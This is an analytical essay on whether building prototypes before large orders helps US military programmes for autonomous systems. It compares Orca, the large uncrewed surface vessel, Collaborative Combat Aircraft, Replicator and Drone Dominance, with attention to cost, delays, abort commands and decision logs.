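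Advocates of reform often cite GAO's figures for 2008. Defense One's *What We Don’t Know About Military Innovation* (2020) reports that costs had grown by at least 25 per cent in nearly half of the programmes, and that the average delay was 21 months. These figures show that the Pentagon had a serious problem, but not that prototypes would have solved it, because they do not compare programmes that built prototypes with programmes that did not.

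Statistical studies have tried to make that comparison. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence and described their findings on cost growth as ambiguous. It reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has studied prototyping for decades, found an apparent benefit for large programmes and for those with less mature technology. Whether prototypes helped depended on the technology, the size of the project and whether decision-makers could act on what they learned. Poor implementation could make cost growth and delays worse.

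Results are ambiguous partly because managers have more reason to build prototypes when they expect trouble. Suppose risky programmes would exceed their budgets by 45 per cent without prototypes and by 35 per cent with them, while safer programmes build no prototypes and overrun by 25 per cent. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that programmes with prototypes did worse by 10 percentage points, even though prototypes reduced their overruns by the same amount. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to compare programmes that were about equally risky at the start, but there are only a limited number of major weapons programmes to compare.

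The broad meaning of "prototype" adds to the difficulty. At a National Academies workshop, speakers used the word for everything from a cheap experiment that proves a concept to rival aircraft competing for a production contract. A manager would learn little about any of these activities from an average across them.

In *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development*, a RAND report, Drezner (1992) concluded that firm rules for choosing a strategy were neither possible nor desirable, and that experienced managers and engineers had to use their judgement. The finding about large and immature programmes is the most relevant to autonomy, because the division of work between operator and machine is often the least mature part. That finding supports the Board's approach much more for a novel armed drone than for a proven vehicle with a better camera.

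### Prototypes that lead nowhere

Critics of prototyping point out that many promising prototypes never enter service. People in defence acquisition call the gap between a successful demonstration and a funded programme the "valley of death". At that stage, the laboratory has finished its work, but the armed service that would use the system has not budgeted to buy it or trained anyone to maintain it.

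The Board recognised that central offices created to speed up development had found it difficult to hand systems over to the services. To help, it wanted an advocate for autonomous systems in each service and a committee of senior officials to secure funding. It named the 5th Fleet as the recipient of the mine-hunter from the start. But its budget covered three years and it planned the handover after four, so the fourth year had no stated funding.

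For the Marines' aircraft, the Board proposed holding a design competition for a production model during the exercise. This could shorten the gap, but it comes close to the overlap between development and production that Packard had criticised. The risk is acceptable for an airframe with standard equipment bays, since the Marines could still change the software and payload afterwards. The risk would be much greater if the competition also fixed the design of the controls.

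Some prototypes should not lead to an acquisition programme. The Board planned its mine-laying experiment in phases, beginning with surface craft and moving to armed undersea vehicles only if the results warranted it. If the surface craft could not reliably detect and home in on warships, the experiment could stop there and the money would still have been well spent. A rejected design can also be useful elsewhere. Northrop's YF-17 lost the Air Force's lightweight fighter competition in the 1970s but became the basis for the Navy's F/A-18.

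Prototyping is therefore better judged by whether its results changed a decision than by the share of prototypes that reach production. A service wastes its money if it learns nothing from a failed prototype or ignores a successful one.

### Demonstrations staged to succeed

A demonstration can also mislead officials into buying a poor system. Its organisers usually want the programme to continue, and they can choose good weather, practised operators and a clear radio link. The Packard Commission described how programme managers had to sell their programmes repeatedly to the services, the Pentagon's central staff and committees of Congress. It thought the resulting "huckster psychology" discouraged them from looking for problems. A polished demonstration would suit such a manager better than an experiment that might fail.

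Public competitions offer a partial remedy. For a separate set of longer-term challenges, the Board wanted clear measures of success and repeated trials, and expected some early attempts to be "wildly unsuccessful". For two cyber-defence contests, it also proposed prizes for the attackers. The defenders' prizes would be ten times larger because attacking is easier, but the attackers would still gain by exposing weaknesses that the defenders might prefer not to mention.

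Smaller experiments can copy this without a public contest. Before the trial, the team writes down which results would lead it to stop or change the design. Testers from outside the team choose when to jam the link, and ordinary crews operate the system. The results may look worse than those from a contractor's demonstration, but they are far more useful for deciding how quickly an operator must be able to intervene.

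### Delay in the face of an enemy

The most urgent objection to experimenting first is that forces may need the system now. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, warned in a memo accompanying the Board's report that "our adversaries are developing autonomous systems at a rapid rate", as quoted by Inside Defense. If a six-year programme would have gone smoothly anyway, a three-year experiment beforehand delays the first delivery by three years. If the programme would otherwise have needed four years of redesign, which the experiment makes unnecessary, the system arrives a year earlier. The objection is therefore stronger when engineers already understand the design well.

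Starting a large programme immediately does not guarantee speed either. The Packard Commission reported that major weapons took 10 to 15 years to acquire, and that their technology was often obsolete by the time it reached the forces. *The Importance of Early Prototyping in Defense Research, Engineering, Acquisition, and Sustainment* (Spero, Topolosky and Kappra, 2020) traces this problem to processes that assume stable mass production and predictable situations. A drone specified years before delivery may face jamming methods that did not exist when its designers chose the radio.

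The Board wanted to judge projects mainly by the time from concept to first use. This keeps teams from using experiments as an excuse for endless research, but it may encourage them to rush the abort trials. A better measure would be the time from concept until ordinary operators can use the system and stop it within the required time.

### Safeguards left for later

A prototype team under pressure tends to build what the audience at a demonstration will see, such as an aircraft finding a target, and to leave out encrypted commands, a protected log and safe behaviour after a lost link. If officials then buy the prototype almost unchanged, engineers have to add these features to a machine that may lack the space, power or processor time for them. For example, a recorder that needs its own connection to a vessel's sonar is much easier to include before the hull is finished.

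The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* noted that the Board did not examine catastrophic failure modes in any depth. The Board did insist that engineers build cyber-security into the architecture from the outset and that red teams look for weaknesses at every stage. But a requirement for timely intervention can easily be lost between a general recommendation and an actual project, as the criteria for the Marines' aircraft show.

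A prototype with a dummy weapon on an empty range does not need every protection that a combat system needs, and adding them all might cost more than the experiment. But the team should include a working abort command and a basic decision log from the first trial. The abort command protects anyone on the range, and without the log the engineers will struggle to explain a surprising result. By using both, the team also learns what the final versions have to do.

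Directive 3000.09 provides some protection because it requires senior approval before operational use of a non-exempt autonomous weapon, even if the service still calls the weapon a prototype. By then, however, the only options may be to send a flawed system or none at all.

### Buying a little at a time

Supporters of early experiments propose to address both delay and missing safeguards by buying a small batch, letting a unit use it, correcting the faults and then buying an improved batch. The Board pointed to the Iraq and Afghanistan wars, when the Pentagon used a "try a little, buy a little" approach to counter improvised bombs. In the best cases, developers and users worked together from design to delivery, and feedback from the field helped them respond when the enemy changed tactics.

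Suppose a military service needs 500 drones. It could buy 20, discover within six months that operators cannot tell which target a drone has chosen, and add that information to the display for the next 50. It would then have to correct only 20 drones instead of all 500. Some soldiers would also get useful equipment much earlier than under a single large contract.

Small batches usually cost more per item. The Packard Commission listed uneconomically small orders among the causes of overpriced spare parts, and the same problem applies to drones. Small batches also produce a mixed fleet. If the abort button sends drones from the first batch home but makes those from the second circle, an operator who moves between units may give the wrong command in an emergency. The service can avoid this by keeping the basic controls and log format the same across batches, and changing them only when a trial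 reveals a serious fault. It then has to update or withdraw the older drones.

Experimenting with prototypes first works best for cheap systems that a factory can change quickly. A service can't buy part of a large warship to try out with a crew, but before ordering the hull it can put the planned control software on an existing boat and let sailors work with it for a season.

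## What happened in programmes that tried prototypes first, and in those that did not?

Since the Defense Science Board recommended experiments before large programmes, the American armed services have bought autonomous systems in several ways. Useful points of comparison are what engineers had built before the service committed to buying, who had used it, what people learned about control and records, what the programme cost, and how long it took. Officials have generally published more about cost and delivery than about control or records.

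| Programme | What existed before the main order | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Orca undersea vehicle | A different vehicle that the manufacturer had built for itself | Cost 64 per cent above the estimate; at least three years late |
| Large surface vessel | Several full-size prototypes | Two-year delay to the first planned purchase |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Two prototype designs that had flown | Production order four months early; main software still to come |
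| Replicator | Different for each system | Hundreds of drones by the deadline, against a goal of thousands |
| Drone Dominance | Small drones that military operators flew in contests | Orders or plans for about 90,000 drones after two rounds |

### Orca: five vehicles before the test vehicle

Orca is an undersea vehicle about the size of a subway car. It would leave port without a crew, and its first job would be to lay mines covertly. The Navy ordered five from Boeing in early 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024).

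Boeing based Orca on Echo Voyager, a vehicle it had already built. The Navy's requirements differed so much that Boeing had to redesign critical components, and GAO found that the company did not identify the full impact until it had started building. For example, Boeing changed the battery to meet the Navy's endurance requirement, and the new battery was still unfinished in March 2023.

Before production, the Navy typically holds a readiness review to check that the manufacturer is prepared to build the system. It did not require one for Orca because it classed the vehicles as prototypes, although it planned to send them to the fleet quickly. It also did not draw up a sound business case with cost and schedule estimates, because Orca was a research and development effort. Because of the size of the order, the Navy had little chance to learn from one vehicle before paying for the next.

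GAO put the overrun at $242 million, or 64 per cent, which implies an original estimate of about $380 million. Boeing had planned to deliver all five vehicles by the end of 2022, but in March 2024 it expected to finish before the end of 2025. The pandemic caused some of the delay. The Navy's programme office replied that it was developing the first autonomous diesel-electric submarine and was still moving faster than a traditional programme. There is no close comparison for testing the claim about speed, because nobody had built such a submarine before.

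While the Navy waited, it paid $73 million for an unplanned sixth vehicle for testing and training. This was the nearest thing to a prototype in the Board's sense, but it arrived in December 2023, almost five years after the main order. Its price accounts for about 30 per cent of the overrun, if all of it is counted. The vehicle also lacked the planned battery and the payload module that carries weapons. Sailors could use it to practise navigating an Orca, but not calling off the release of a mine, when they would most need control.

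Buying one vehicle first would have let Boeing correct its mistakes in one hull instead of five. It might not have produced a working fleet any sooner, though, because the battery would have taken just as long to develop. The Navy has agreed to hold readiness reviews before it buys more than the first six.

### The large surface vessel: Congress wants proof

The Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel would be a ship of 1,000 to 2,000 tons, possibly with 16 to 32 missile tubes. A Pentagon development office produced four prototypes to explore the idea. They cost about $370 million over three years, including the control software. In 2020, before that work had finished, the Navy asked Congress for $464 million for large and medium vessels.

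The Senate Armed Services Committee authorised none of the money the Navy requested. Legislators called the request "excessive procurement ahead of satisfactory testing", according to SDQuébec's *Congress skeptical of Navy’s unmanned vessels plans* (2020). Yet about half of the money would have bought two more prototypes for testing, so Congress was partly refusing to pay for the evidence it wanted. A House subcommittee proposed restricting purchases until the Navy could certify suitable machinery and 30 consecutive days of autonomous operation (Defense News, *The Pentagon wants to forge ahead with robot warships*, 2020).

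The Navy changed its plans to comply with the legislation that followed, and later moved the first purchase from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2027. It said the delay reduced the risk of settling requirements, writing design specifications and testing machinery at the same time.

By mid-2023 the Navy's prototype ships had covered more than 100,000 nautical miles autonomously, but they still required constant monitoring offshore and a hands-on crew near the coast. If constant monitoring takes one person's full attention, an operator could direct only one ship at a time, and each ship would need at least three operators a day in eight-hour shifts, even with nobody on board. That would remove much of the saving the Navy hoped for.

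GAO found in 2022 that the Navy had not established criteria for evaluating its uncrewed prototypes. Without such criteria, a high mileage is hard to interpret. If operators had to intervene 100 times in 100,000 miles, that might be excellent for a survey ship in empty water but unacceptable for a ship carrying missiles through a busy strait.

Most of the proof Congress asked for concerns endurance. In December 2024 the Navy announced that it had run an engine system for future uncrewed vessels continuously for 720 hours, or 30 days, the last major milestone in a series of tests (NAVSEA, *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program*, 2024). A draft of the fiscal 2026 defence bill would have gone further by requiring a 720-hour operational demonstration with no maintenance or repair, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Congress Wants Navy Drone Ships Built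 With No Crew Option*. This is a sensible demand, because an uncrewed ship has no engineer aboard to maintain its engine. But a ship could sail for 30 days without a fault even if nobody tested whether it would stop when ordered.

According to a summary in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, another legislative provision would withhold money for the Navy's common control software until the Navy hands over its test and experimentation reports and the Chief of Naval Operations validates what operational users need.

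Waiting also has drawbacks. The Navy awarded six companies about $104 million for studies of the large vessel in 2020 and 2022. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in April, one senator complained that manufacturers still did not know exactly what the Navy wanted them to build. The House committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would restrict the vessels until the Navy decides how it will use them (Defense Daily's *HASC Looks To Restrict USV Deliveries Without Navy CONOPS And Strategy*). The Navy had set up a squadron to work on that question in May 2019, but seven years of access to prototypes had evidently not settled it, at least to Congress's satisfaction.

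### Collaborative Combat Aircraft: the aircraft before the software

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that will accompany crewed fighters, extend their sensors and weapons, and take some of the risks pilots would otherwise face. The Air Force had General Atomics and Anduril build competing prototypes. General Atomics flew its prototype in August 2025, about 15 months after receiving its contract, and Anduril followed in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*.

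In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production, four months ahead of schedule. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long term (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). The Air Force declined to disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft they cover, so outsiders cannot yet calculate what prototyping saved or cost.

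For the airframe, this is close to what the Board recommended, because the Air Force could examine two flying aircraft before committing. But it has not yet chosen the main software that will fly them. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027. That software will largely determine what a fighter pilot can order a drone to do, what the drone shows the pilot and what it records.

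Buying the software separately from the aircraft makes sense because software changes much faster than airframes. The government owns the architecture that connects them, so the Air Force can replace a poor software supplier without replacing the aircraft. It said in February 2026 that it had already run autonomous software on both prototypes using this architecture. It will also pay the full licence fee only if a supplier provides a capability "aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". A supplier may therefore lose money if pilots report that a drone takes too long to break off an attack, provided that the contract treats a faster response as a need.

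The risk is that the software will turn out to need more hardware, such as extra storage for a decision log or another antenna for the abort command. After 2027, engineers may have to add that hardware to aircraft the Air Force already owns. Replacing the software supplier could also mean repeating the abort tests.

The Air Force has an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how its crews should use these aircraft. Neither Military Times nor AVweb mentions the unit's findings in reporting the production decision, so it is unclear how much user trials, as opposed to flight tests, influenced the order.

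### Replicator: a number and a deadline

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023 with a promise that the Pentagon would field thousands of affordable drones within two years and learn to buy such weapons faster. She had been watching troops experiment with new technology in the Pacific and decided that the Pentagon was buying too little of it, according to *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). Users' experiments helped to inspire the programme, but its main public measure of success was the number of drones.

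Senior officials told Robertson in January 2025 that Replicator was on schedule. When the deadline passed in August, current and former officials suggested that units had received hundreds of systems (DefenseScoop (2025)). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times (2025)). T. S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until a few months earlier, said the goal had been on track when he left (Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Officials also told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. That is real progress for a two-year effort, but drones still on order do not meet Hicks's promise to put drones in the field.

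Supporters argue that Replicator's more important promise was to change how the Pentagon buys, and some later evidence supports them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, published the rules for its first Drone Dominance contest in December 2025 and held the contest two months later. It may have learned to move this fast from Replicator, but a new administration also wanted drones quickly.

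Reports on Replicator's technology are less encouraging. The radio station WJBC, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service for the lower delivery figure and continuing technical problems. These summaries do not show which systems failed or whether the faults affected operators' control. Two accidents with uncrewed boats show more clearly what can go wrong.

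### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025, during a Navy test at Channel Islands Harbor, an uncrewed vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that rescuers recovered the boat's captain from the water and that he declined medical attention. The uncrewed vessel had reportedly received an inadvertent command, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*.

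The vessel appears to have acted on a command that nobody meant to give. This is also a failure of direction, because operators need to be able to prevent movement as well as order it. A simple safeguard is a lock that disconnects the engine during towing and that only a person on the scene can release. A remote abort button would have helped the captain only if its user had noticed the acceleration and reacted before the boats pulled apart or capsized.

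The other accident happened in July, in a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, identified the manufacturers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), video that Reuters obtained shows one boat adrift while the other approaches at high speed.

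At 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second, the moving boat would cover more than 150 metres in the ten seconds an operator might need to notice the stationary boat, decide to stop and get a command through. An operator busy with the stalled boat would probably need longer. Software that detects obstacles and stops the boat by itself is the better defence at that speed, and the operator's job is to check beforehand that it works.

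An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. That would fit a common problem in programmes that combine products from several companies, where each part can pass its own company's tests but a "stop" message from one part never reaches another. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, and the video of the collision does not show which command or message failed, so the public has only one person's account of the cause.

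The Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris defended the safety of its product, and the reason for the pause is not public. The Pentagon described its tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

This is a fair defence of testing, since a collision during a trial is better than one in a fleet operation. The timing is harder to defend, because the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was already building dozens of boats a month. Any fault that required a change to the hull or engine controls would have affected many boats, and early experiments are supposed to find such faults before that happens.

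### From Replicator to a new command

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that it had moved all of Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, within Special Operations Command. It requested $53.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to the military news site Task & Purpose.

The new figure is about 237 times the old one, but much of the difference is a change in what the budget line covers. An official explained that the request brings together all the Department's unmanned efforts, including procurement, training and maintenance. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the money. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, attributes the same total to "Drone Dominance" and divides it as follows:

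| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defence against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Testing has no heading of its own, although some of the money under these headings may pay for it. If the Pentagon buys many more drones while its test ranges and staff stay the same, each new type will get less attention from testers.

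There seems to be no public report of how much of this request Congress has agreed to fund. Defence authorisation bills, such as the House's, mainly set policy and spending limits, and Congress provides the money separately. On 14 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for roughly another $50 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. He called this a one-time investment and expected the Pentagon to deal with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems this year and millions later. Oliverio cautions that the $50 billion may not be only for drones.

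The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation from Congress, would link procurement more closely with combat operations. Until it exists, a team called Project Agincourt will test a method in which operators and companies adapt equipment together in short cycles, and units near the front have more say over decisions and money (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

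This arrangement could give operators the influence the Board wanted them to have. A squad that finds an abort command confusing could tell the engineers directly and perhaps have a new version within weeks. But operators in combat have more reason to ask for range and accuracy than for a log that will help an investigator next year, so somebody outside the unit would still have to insist on the log.

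### Drone Dominance: users' trials before each order

Drone Dominance is a $1.1 billion programme to buy cheap one-way attack drones through four rounds of contests called Gauntlets. The Pentagon announces prices and quantities beforehand, military operators fly the drones, and the best performers receive orders. Officials deliberately avoided overly prescriptive technical specifications, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*.

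In the first round of the Drone Dominance Program, at Fort Benning in early 2026, 25 companies flew roughly 800 sorties in two weeks, according to the programme's leader in Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. The tasks included finding stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away, with no jamming (Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*). The Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones afterwards.

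The second round was more demanding, with several stages set out in S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Companies first flew their own drones in a qualifying event in Michigan, where 49 firms competed and 19 advanced (Terrill, *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry*, 2026). Each system that advanced then had to pass a production test, which required the company to deliver a paid order of 120 drones on time. The companies had about three days to train military teams, who took over for the final contest. Under the rules, companies did not know the full scenarios in advance and could not expect to help the operators during them.

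The operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone at Fort Carson, Colorado. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). At the posted prices of $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, buying equal numbers of each would cost $240 million, excluding munitions.

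Companies probably improved their designs between rounds, but the comparison officials made exaggerates how much. Officials pointed to a large improvement, from only 24 per cent of drones flying 10 kilometres in the first round to all 11 types in the long-range contest flying 15 kilometres in the second. But the second round's qualifying event had already excluded any long-range drone that could not fly 10 kilometres, and companies no longer had to enter the same drone for both kinds of mission.

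The rules describe even an order for 8,000 drones as a "prototype" delivery because the programme uses a law meant for prototype projects, but by any ordinary standard this is production. The sequence of trial, purchase and redesign resembles the small-batch buying that the Board pointed to, except that the batches are very large. By the third round the Pentagon may have bought or ordered 90,000 drones, and correcting a fault in the control stations for that many would be expensive.

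### Did control or records affect the scores?

S2MARTS lists performance, operators' opinions, compliance with rules on where parts come from, and the ability to manufacture in quantity. Performance includes speed of deployment, pace of missions, strike accuracy and the mental load on operators. Operators judge how easy a drone is to set up, fly and carry.

Rewarding a lower mental load for operators could make timely intervention more likely, because an overloaded operator will be slower to notice a wrong target. Each drone also needed a command link and a device that shows whether its munition is safe or armed, and companies had to submit a video of the device arming the munition and making it safe again. But the list in the scoring section does not include the time needed to call off an attack. The list is open-ended and the Pentagon keeps its scoring method secret, so outsiders cannot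 tell whether a drone that failed to respond to an abort command would have lost points.

Keeping the formula secret makes it harder for companies to design a drone merely to exploit it, but also gives them less reason to spend money on features the published criteria omit. First place in a mission area is worth 8,000 drones, or $36 million for the long-range type, compared with $18 million for fifth place. A company that adds a $50 recorder to each of 8,000 drones will spend $400,000 without knowing whether this improves its rank.

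S2MARTS's list of features that may distinguish a good system includes automated target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and software that lets a drone continue its mission after losing its link. This software helps against jamming, but nobody can stop the drone once the link is lost. A drone that then chose its own target would normally need senior approval under Directive 3000.09.

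S2MARTS prefers control equipment that transmits live video and position data for testers. This data would help an investigator establish where a drone flew and what its camera filmed, but not why it chose its target. The transmission would also stop when the link failed, which is when the drone would begin acting alone.

The organisers could test control at little extra cost. The second round averaged about 81 flights for each type of drone. If they had ordered an abort at random on one flight in five, each type would have had about 16 abort attempts. Even 16 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 17 per cent, so the test would identify only the worst designs, but that would still be useful to know before ordering thousands of drones.

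### Ukraine's remote-controlled boats

Ukraine also used and redesigned its sea drones rapidly. They are mainly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, according to Jeans, and they have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. The American programme therefore has to automate much of the hardest work, which Ukraine left to human operators.

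Robertson reports that Ukrainian soldiers mostly bought small Chinese drones and then modified them. Soldiers who can alter the drones they fly do not have to write a requirement and wait for a contractor. One design from this environment did well in the first Drone Dominance round, on an American range. The Precision Shrike, which the British firm Skycutter offered with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, scored 99.3. An optical fibre connects it to its operator, so radio jamming cannot cut the link.

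This is good evidence that wartime users can arrive at effective weapons quickly, but weaker evidence about autonomous ones. A person steering a boat remotely can usually redirect it at once while the link holds, and its designers have much less machine reasoning to record. Ukraine also constantly tests its weapons against a real enemy, which no peacetime programme can do. Hegseth concluded that armed forces need a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than a particular type of drone.

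### How much can these cases prove?

These programmes cannot show whether prototypes save money, because there are only a handful of them and no service bought the same system both with and without early trials. Their technologies also differ greatly. The second Drone Dominance qualifier used up at least 20 drones from each entrant, but the Navy could not realistically use up 20 submarines in a trial. Good results with a $4,500 drone therefore do not show that a contest would have prevented Orca's problems.

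The measures of success also differ. Auditors have documented Orca's overrun, but the number of Replicator drones is secret and the Air Force has not published the price of its combat aircraft. The Air Force programme's early production decision shows that it met a schedule, but it may be years before anyone knows whether the aircraft work well with pilots.

The Pentagon has used the word "prototype" for both five submarines and tens of thousands of attack drones, so it is more useful to compare programmes by whether anyone learned something in time to change the order. Orca's main problems emerged after construction had begun. Doubts about testing helped to postpone the purchase of the large surface vessel. The combat aircraft flew before the production decision, but their main software was still undecided. In Drone Dominance, the trials determine which companies receive orders.

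The most useful discoveries about control came from running real equipment at sea. The surface prototypes showed that a supposedly uncrewed ship still needed constant attention, and the accidents off California showed that boats could move when nobody intended them to and fail to stop when they should. This supports the Board's view that people discover what they need by using a system, but it does not show that they discover it cheaply or that a service will wait for the answer before starting production.
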